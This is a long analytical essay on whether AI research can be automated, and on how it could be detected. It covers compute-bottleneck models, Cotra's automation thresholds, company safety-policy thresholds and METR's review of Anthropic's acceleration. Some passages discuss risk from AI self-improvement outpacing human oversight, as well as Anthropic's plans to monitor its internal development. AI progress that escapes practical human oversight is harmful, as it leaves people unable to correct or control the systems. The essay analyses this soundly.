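If *K*, *L* and therefore the effective effort *F* all start at 1, and σ is 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.43, then ten times as many researchers raise *F* to 2.4, and a thousand times as many raise it to 4.5. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and *F* approaches 2^2.33, or about 5, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make the effort only about five times as productive. As effort nears this ceiling, it almost stops growing, while ideas keep getting harder to find. At an *r* of 1.5, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 1.6 times as long as the last, unless the company bought more chips.

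Small changes in σ greatly change the ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, works through a similar case with ρ at −0.2, or a σ of about 0.83. The ceiling in that case is a speed-up of about 30 times.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If chips and staff can easily replace each other, companies should shift strongly towards whichever is getting cheaper.

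The basic model gave an estimate for σ of 2.58, far above 1. A second version assumes that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, so the computing power each experiment requires grows along with those models. Under this assumption the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Depending on the assumption, the same data therefore suggest either that limited computing power would not block rapid progress or that it would block it completely.

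Better algorithms do not remove the compute bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company will probably use the gain to train a stronger model, and an experiment at that new level will need as much compute as the old one did. Eth and Davidson had suggested more efficient experiments as a way around the bottleneck, but in Whitfill and Wu's second model this works only if experiments can stay small while the leading models improve.

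Small experiments can replace some large ones. Researchers have long used small training runs to predict the performance of much larger ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions in their second model but assume that AI will be no better than people at making them. If automated researchers learned to extract more from small experiments, a shortage of computing power would limit progress less. It is unknown how well they could do this, and some improvements only produce a benefit at large scale.

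Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much confidence. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates a very different split for that year, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but it probably changed over the years. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that such a change could make their result for near-frontier experiments badly wrong.

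In the middle case, where σ equals 1, adding researchers always helps, but it helps less if computing power does not grow with them. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of the research input at leading companies. Every estimate of *r* must then be divided by three, which lowers even 1.9 to about 0.6. At that level the loop fades, although the first wave of automated researchers could still speed up research considerably.

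A company could narrow these possibilities by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and measuring how much progress each makes. It could also survey its managers, at far lower cost, about how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. Companies can easily get such figures, but outsiders cannot.

### Data, hard tasks and training time

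Language models have learned mostly from internet text, the supply of which is on course to grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress after 2028. If much of what people call algorithmic progress has come from better data, improving algorithms alone would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

Developers have a way around the shortage of data in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an automated researcher can change a training method, run a test and see whether the score has improved. It could also filter existing data and build new practice problems. In biology, by contrast, the check may be a slow and costly laboratory trial. The shortage of data therefore seems less likely to slow progress in AI research than in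 the fields where people would later use the AI.

AI might also automate most research tasks but be unable to do the rest. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the other tasks depended on it, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. This is a reason to doubt that research will be fully automated, rather than to doubt what would follow, but it would limit the speed-up along the way.

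The usual reply is that the human share would not stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which each advance in AI both yields more research labour from the same chips and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, which Chan and colleagues summarise, likewise finds that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. Both results concern what could happen in principle. The first model leaves out limits on computing power, and hardly any data exist on which research tasks would take longest to automate.

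Nathan Lambert doubts that the pattern of recent progress points to an explosion. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that AI is getting more reliable at a wide range of tasks rather than vastly superhuman at a few. He expects AI to become far better than people at finding bugs, but he expects the software it works on to remain subject to largely the same constraints. A commenter replied that forecasts such as AI 2027 assume AI that beats people at the whole job of AI research, not just coding. The commenter defended the possibility of rapid acceleration, but expected superhuman coders to speed up research only about threefold and was uncertain how much progress would come from much faster research labour.

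*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop could start and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one. However efficient that process becomes, total efficiency can at most double, because the other still uses as much computing power as before. The paper calls this a growth spurt. It seems most likely where AI can easily check its own work, for instance when it speeds up existing code, and less likely in the search for new model designs.

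The last obstacle is the time it takes to train a model. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. If every improvement had to wait for a new run of that length, there could be at most four generations of AI a year. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training, and they can use gains in training efficiency to finish runs sooner. Nobody has shown how much either method would reduce the delay.

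Ord examines what such delays would do. He calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 29 months, and efficiency would become infinite at the end. That requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If it has any minimum, even a few minutes, only a finite number of generations can happen before a given date, and each adds a finite improvement, so efficiency remains finite.

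Growth can still be extremely rapid if generations have a minimum length. If a system's score on some measure of ability were squared every three months, a score of 2 would become 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year, even though every generation took the same time. Ord thinks a less extreme path is quite plausible. On this path, generations get shorter and growth speeds up as AI takes over research. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth would continue at a high but steady rate, and it would eventually level off as the technology approached some limit.

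Ord also warns against reading too much into early signs. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. Observers still could not tell from these figures whether it was heading for an explosion in the mathematical sense, because that depends on what happens much later.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

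AI already does a large share of the coding at leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this has started what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more people or computing power.

They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to *r*. They set it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had each been tripling every year. The second is how much more capable models become when software gets more efficient. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and on their figures each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third, the hardest to measure, is how much an extra point of capability adds to research.

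With these values, the loop sustains itself only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet was released, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, short of the 15% required. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would yield only about 1.5 times as much research effort, rather than the doubling the loop requires.

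The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own impressions, and technical workers surveyed elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Writing code faster also speeds up only part of research. Both points make it less likely that the loop had become self-sustaining.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they list a newer estimate that it grows tenfold. Using that estimate in their formula, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which a gain of 9% would exceed. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is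 reasonable, but revising one input could overturn it.

The 9% is also an average over a period that began with AI being of doubtful help to engineers and ended with it doing much of their coding, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

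Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that make it useful in the rest of the economy. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate rapidly, at least at first. AI might solve old problems in mathematics while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check. It might also become very good at raising models' test scores without making the deeper discoveries that would let them learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings.

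### How large a speed-up the premise needs

Much of the research on this subject is about whether growth would become explosive, which in several of the models means reaching infinity in a finite time. Premise 1 is the far weaker claim that AI would improve much faster than it does now, which could be true even if the loop eventually faded.

Automation could bring rapid progress even if *r* is 0.8. Suppose that efficiency would otherwise double every six months, and that automation initially multiplies research effort by five. The first doubling would then take 1.2 months, and each later one about 19% longer than the last. Despite this slowdown, efficiency would still double six times in the first year, which would have taken three years at the old pace. The eventual slowdown would therefore do little to help a government trying to prepare.

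The example assumes that the extra researchers can keep running useful experiments. If every worthwhile experiment must be nearly as large as a frontier training run, and AI is no better than people at learning from smaller ones, millions of automated researchers might add little to what thousands of people could do. That would seriously weaken the premise. This uncertainty seems more important to the premise than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

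Rapid progress also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after full automation, efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten. At the recent pace, this would amount to 6 to 16 years of AI progress. The range is a judgement, but even its lower end leaves room for several years of progress to happen in one. A speed-up of that size would be enough for premise 1, which needs only a large acceleration.

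## Whether the automation of AI research is one event or many steps

The second premise is that the automation of AI research, unlike AGI, has a point definite enough to forecast and to recognise afterwards. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, although people were still running the research. Readers of the figures disagreed about whether the event they had forecast had begun.

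### Dismissing the staff

Ajeya Cotra gives an unusually explicit definition in Planned Obsolescence. She counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%.

Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one leaves out law, management and all other work outside AI research. Applying it still takes a good deal of judgement. No company will dismiss its researchers as a test, so observers would have to estimate the loss, and they would first have to agree on which benchmarks are relevant. Cotra herself calls the 25% a "pretty arbitrary threshold".

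To show how much the number matters, she describes three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy. Farmers have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but if all the people left farming, output would fall by 100%, because nobody would operate the machines. Farming would reach adequacy once machines could produce anything at all on their own. It would reach parity once losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It would reach supremacy once output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since the best a human partner can do is defer to the computer on every move.

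To compare the thresholds, let *P* be the rate of progress with people and AI working together, *H* the rate if the people worked without AI, and *A* the rate if the AI worked without people.

| Threshold | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Adequacy | *A* > 0 |
| Parity | *A* > *H* |
| Cotra's full automation | *A* > 0.75*P* |
| Supremacy | *A* > *P* |

Suppose a company makes 10 points of progress a year with people and AI together, 2 with people alone and 3 with AI alone. It has reached parity, even though its progress would fall by 70% without its staff. To meet Cotra's definition of full automation, the AI working alone would have to go from 3 points to 7.5. That is far beyond parity in this example, though Cotra describes her definition as somewhat beyond it.

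Parity therefore depends on how much people rely on AI, as well as on what AI can do alone. Cotra thinks farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machines. Machines working alone would then need to produce less than a tenth of today's output for farming to reach parity, although they now produce nothing. In AI research, too, parity could come soon after adequacy if researchers could do almost nothing without their AI tools.

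Cotra's estimates put the automation of AI research about two years away or about five, depending on which threshold one means. She thinks today's AI agents are probably not yet adequate. If they replaced all the researchers, she expects they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she would not be shocked to learn that they were already adequate. She expects adequacy in the next couple of years, thinks parity could take another couple, and expects supremacy within one more year. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast, and this applies to the automation of AI research as much as to AGI.

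The spread is still small in years compared with the AI Impacts surveys, where switching between two definitions of near-complete automation moved the date by at least 56 years. Cotra's dates are close together because she expects parity to put millions of AI researchers to work, which would make the last step very quick. The second premise therefore depends partly on the first, because if the software feedback loop faded, supremacy might come decades after parity, and the choice of threshold would matter about as much as it does for AGI.

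Some of the thresholds would also be hard to notice. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI as soon as it could barely manage alone, so we may never know when it reached adequacy.

### The thresholds in company policies

AI companies have had to choose thresholds too, because their safety policies tie precautions to them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is rated High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. The higher level, Critical, means full automation. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research agent or by enabling OpenAI to produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months.

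Google DeepMind's 2025 framework treats acceleration and automation as separate levels. The company reaches the acceleration level when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the automation level when AI can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic calls its threshold "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

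These policies mix two questions: how much of the work AI does and how fast AI is improving. A company whose researchers relied heavily on AI could double its pace of progress and still need those researchers. It would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of Cotra's definition. Another company might automate all its research but progress at much the same speed as before because it was short of chips. It would meet Cotra's definition without the acceleration that makes the milestone worth forecasting.

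A threshold based on speed is useful because a company can check it against its own records. But the company needs a baseline, and these policies use different ones. OpenAI uses 2024, Anthropic uses the fastest sustained period before AI mattered much, and Google DeepMind uses unspecified historical rates.

One can also argue on safety grounds for a threshold well short of full automation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It agreed that the models of that time posed a very low risk of catastrophe, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If the danger is that AI improves faster than people can respond, it can arise while people still do some of the research.

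Anthropic's threshold also works as a deadline. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the company reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased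 models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so the findings rest on Anthropic's records and its staff's accounts.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified, roughly, if someone can state it clearly and grade the result. For its main measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025.

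| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main figure implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate to anywhere between 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, and 2.9. METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

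The figure of 1.4 for models from all developers is another reason for caution. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

On the other side, METR had evidence about models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these internal models make it harder to argue, as a sceptic could from public models alone, that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. The internal models are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the technical documentation for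 its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes this difference.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these factors could explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

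The 80% figure matters most for the argument about automation, but it is among METR's weakest numbers. It is a subjective estimate that METR calls very uncertain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

METR's central figures nevertheless give a rough idea of where Anthropic stood on Cotra's scale. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2 and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. Losing its AI would then have slowed Anthropic's progress by about 40%. At parity, losing all its researchers would slow progress by less than that. Losing Anthropic's researchers would almost certainly have slowed it far more, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The calculation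 is crude, since AI was already helping a little in the earlier period, but it suggests that a company can double its pace well before it reaches parity, and perhaps before it reaches adequacy.

Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Staff also described "signs of life" that suggested AI might soon make important contributions by itself.

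In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. People had voted by emoji without much thought, and making an employee faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. An experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and it may produce nothing useful.

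METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. This bears on the objection that experiments will run short of computing power, which is the most serious one to the first premise. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and says it is not confident in its current view.

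### What Anthropic removed from the report

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it could not publish the redacted material.

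Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially valuable and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some force, because if the acceleration is dangerous, a public account of its causes could spread it. But it also means that the best evidence is the least likely to become public.

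METR disclosed two other facts about the process. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Neither fact casts much doubt on the main estimate, but METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

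METR lists reasons its estimate could be too low or too high. The acceleration could be larger if automating further research tasks is speeding up progress again. It could be smaller in practice, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and nobody knows how far the gains carry over to open-ended work. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would exaggerate any later increase. A slow baseline would also make the company's own threshold look easier to reach than it is, because the threshold compares current progress with the company's fastest sustained period before AI mattered.

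### When Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed within about three months.

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic said it | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Amended prospectus for its share offering | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
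| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the last two entries can both be true, though they are only a day apart and seem to contradict each other. The system card concerns a single released model. In the prospectus, Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers acceleration that the company observes or expects.

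The August statement looks less careful in hindsight. Anthropic had also written a private version of the risk report, which METR read. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had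 already crossed the threshold.

So the crossing may have come in July or in November, or it may still lie ahead if one counts only acceleration that a released model has demonstrated. Anthropic had written the definition in advance and had better data on its own progress than anyone else, yet it could not clearly date the crossing. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing, and even an exact numerical threshold cannot give a precise date.

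An uncertainty of four months in the date matters little to a government that wants a few years' warning, but it is too much for a company that has promised to finish its security work before the threshold is crossed, because four months may be most of the time it has left. McCandlish said in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to the threshold.

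### Weak and strong recursion

If progress has doubled while people still lead the work, AI research may be automated gradually, with no obvious point to forecast. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a version of this objection by distinguishing two kinds of self-improvement.

Ball calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball thinks this is the normal pattern in the history of technology, and that AI has followed it for years. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, no technology has done this.

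Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specified those tasks, working towards goals that managers had set.

He also thinks METR needed to rule out more than faster growth in training compute. Companies also need computing power to run finished models, and Anthropic's coding, experiment design and data generation all depend on it. Every leading company has enormously increased the computing power it uses for this since METR's baseline period. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both commenting in a personal capacity, were also sceptical. Between them, they criticised the public report's lack of empirical rigour and observed that Anthropic's spending on computing seemed to be growing even faster than its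 models' capabilities.

The point about computing power is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration can sustain itself. If Anthropic has to keep multiplying its spending to stay at twice the old pace, the growth will slow when money or chips run short. But the point doesn't rule out AI as the cause, because a company that automates its research will spend heavily on running AI researchers, just as it would spend on salaries if it hired people.

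Strong recursion has two drawbacks as a milestone for forecasters who want a definite event. Ball describes the situation he fears as one with "no or little practical human oversight", which is as much a matter of degree as Cotra's 25%. Strong recursion may also come too late. Ball says that weak recursion could make AI improve faster than ever before over the coming year or so, and could make the leading systems much more dangerous in fields such as biology and code-breaking. Anyone who waited for strong recursion would miss the start of that acceleration. Kokotajlo made the same argument against waiting for a rise in GDP.

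Cotra read METR's results very differently. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic's announcement, she judged that the company had already crossed its threshold. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thought the results put AI progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and was mainly surprised that other people had not expected them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

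Cotra's extrapolation is conditional. METR measured one change of pace, and its cause is partly a guess. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, which makes further acceleration more likely but doesn't show that each round of improvement will be faster than the last.

### Forecasting several thresholds

Forecasters could answer the objection that automation is gradual by forecasting several points along the way. They could give separate dates for when AI doubles a company's pace, for adequacy and parity, and for when dismissing the staff would slow progress by less than 25%.

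A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion should put the later thresholds close together, and one who expects the software feedback loop to fade should spread them over many years. Two people who give the same date for a doubling could then discover that they disagree about nearly everything after it, which a single date for "automated AI research" would hide.

People who forecast AGI could also replace one vague date with several precise ones, and to some extent they already do, as the two Metaculus questions show. Research automation is therefore better defined than AGI only in that it is easier to measure, because it concerns one kind of work, done by a few thousand people at a handful of companies that keep detailed records of it. The change is still gradual. The second premise fails if it requires one natural point that everyone would recognise, but it is reasonable if people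 need only choose a threshold, forecast when AI will cross it and later judge roughly when it did, provided that someone independent can see the data.

### What to measure along the way

Several indicators of research automation are available, and each measures something slightly different. Researchers' reports of their own productivity are the easiest to collect, but they are often ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what Anthropic's reported fourfold gain would have to mean. On one straightforward reading, the company would be just as well off if it lost all its AI assistance but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thinks it very unlikely that AI helps Anthropic that much. An engineer who says "four times" may mean only that certain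 programming tasks take a quarter of the time.

The amount of code that people produce is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what this implies for research as a whole, of which coding is only a part. Under every economic model he tried, Kwa (2026) found that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the average researcher. The result assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and that the code is no more verbose. This is a large assumption, because AI can easily write verbose code, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his modelling and his conclusion.

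Controlled trials avoid both problems in principle, because experimenters can let developers use AI for some tasks and forbid it for others. A METR trial with data from February to June 2025 found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why they no longer trust its results. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make it look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably measure the time developers spent on a task when they ran several AI agents at once.

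This problem will probably get worse as AI improves, because the more researchers depend on AI, the harder it is to find out how they would do without it. Parity and Anthropic's requirement that AI be the cause both depend on that comparison. Cotra's definition depends instead on how AI would do without people. A company could test this on a small scale by giving AI agents a research project and a fixed amount of computing power, letting nobody intervene, and comparing their results with an ordinary team's. A success would not show that AI could run the whole company, but repeated failures would be good evidence that it had not reached adequacy.

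Benchmark scores bear most directly on the first premise, because they measure how fast AI itself is improving. But they become less informative as models approach full marks, and METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers METR's central finding significant despite its limits, but thinks it makes defining AI-driven self-improvement more pressing for anyone who wants to regulate it.

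The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, doubted in 2026 that new data would settle the dispute over automated AI research. The reaction to METR's report supports that doubt so far. Ball and Cotra both take seriously the finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but Ball sees the familiar process of people using a better tool, while Cotra sees a possible early stage of an explosion. They would have more to argue about if the pace doubled again without a matching rise in spending, or if AI on its own began to make important contributions to model training. Anthropic would learn of either development first, and it decides how much of the evidence METR can publish.

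## Whether AI can automate its own research before it can do most other work

The third premise is that AI can take over AI research while people are still better at most other work. If it can't, a forecast for the automation of AI research amounts to a forecast for AGI. The premise looks strong for the parts of research that a company can check easily, such as writing code and running experiments. It looks much weaker for deciding which experiments to run, which full automation also requires.

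### The case for AI research coming first

Chan and colleagues give four reasons companies may automate AI research before most other work. The work is mostly digital. Many of its results have clear measures of success. A company that automated it would gain a major advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have better data on this work than anyone else, because they do it themselves.

AI research is digital work, so an automated researcher needs neither a robot body nor a laboratory. This distinguishes it from nursing and plumbing, but not from accountancy, insurance or tax law, which are also done at a screen. If "most other work" includes physical work, AI could automate its own research first simply because robots improve slowly. The harder test is whether AI can do AI research before it can do most other office work, which depends on the other three reasons.

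AI researchers can test some of their results quickly, whereas a lawyer may not find out for years whether a contract was well drafted. But much of AI research is harder to evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm made models better.

According to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 blog post, every company serious about winning the AI race "is trying to automate one job", its own research. The post argues that these companies make AI good at other work mainly to earn or raise money, and that they will keep putting research first until automating it stops making them faster. It gives this as the reason almost all the competent agents of 2025 were coding agents.

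AI companies can also record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it. Few law firms or hospitals would let an AI company record their staff this way. The post lists tasks that suit this method, including turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small faults, spotting anomalies in data, and monitoring long training runs for problems. The list does not include choosing good ideas. Companies have the least useful data on this part of research, which is also the hardest to automate, because the few results that show whether an idea was good arrive long after someone had it.

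The commercial advantage and the data are reasons to expect companies to put more effort into automating AI research than into automating other work. But they do not make the research itself easier, and if it is hard enough, it can still be among the last jobs to be automated.

If effort is what matters, though, AI research might be automated fairly steadily, while a teacher or a novelist notices little for longer and then sees a more abrupt change. The post predicts this, along with a year or two in which the public models do worse at unrelated work than they could because the best staff are busy improving AI's research skills. This can be tested, because if AI is bad at some office job only because nobody has tried to make it good, a modest effort should fix that quickly.

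### The case for the two milestones coinciding

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the main opposing argument in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which disputes the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They say a whole research job takes far more than abstract reasoning. The AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human colleagues, carry complicated projects through over a long time and, in many fields, handle equipment. They expect AI to have automated a broad range of more routine jobs before it can do all this, which is a stronger claim than that research and other work will be automated at the same time.

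As evidence, they used a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from O*NET, a database of American occupations. They judged that AI could do only six of the tasks, and only one of the five most important, by abstract reasoning alone.

This list of medical scientists' tasks is a poor guide to AI research because it includes work that AI researchers don't do, such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. A few of the other tasks do have counterparts in AI research, including planning and directing studies and developing new methods, both of which Erdil and Barnett marked as needing more than abstract reasoning. They also had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or someone to be physically present. AI research mostly doesn't require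 physical presence. The labels from Erdil and Barnett and from GPT-4.5 are all guesses, and nobody tested whether AI could do the tasks.

Their argument about agency and long projects applies much better. An AI researcher may work on a new training method for months, and has to notice when a promising result comes from a bug, remember why an earlier attempt failed, abandon an approach that isn't working, and persuade colleagues to share computing time. Auditors and project managers do much the same in their own work, so an AI with these abilities in a general form would need little more than training in the specifics of each job to do most office work.

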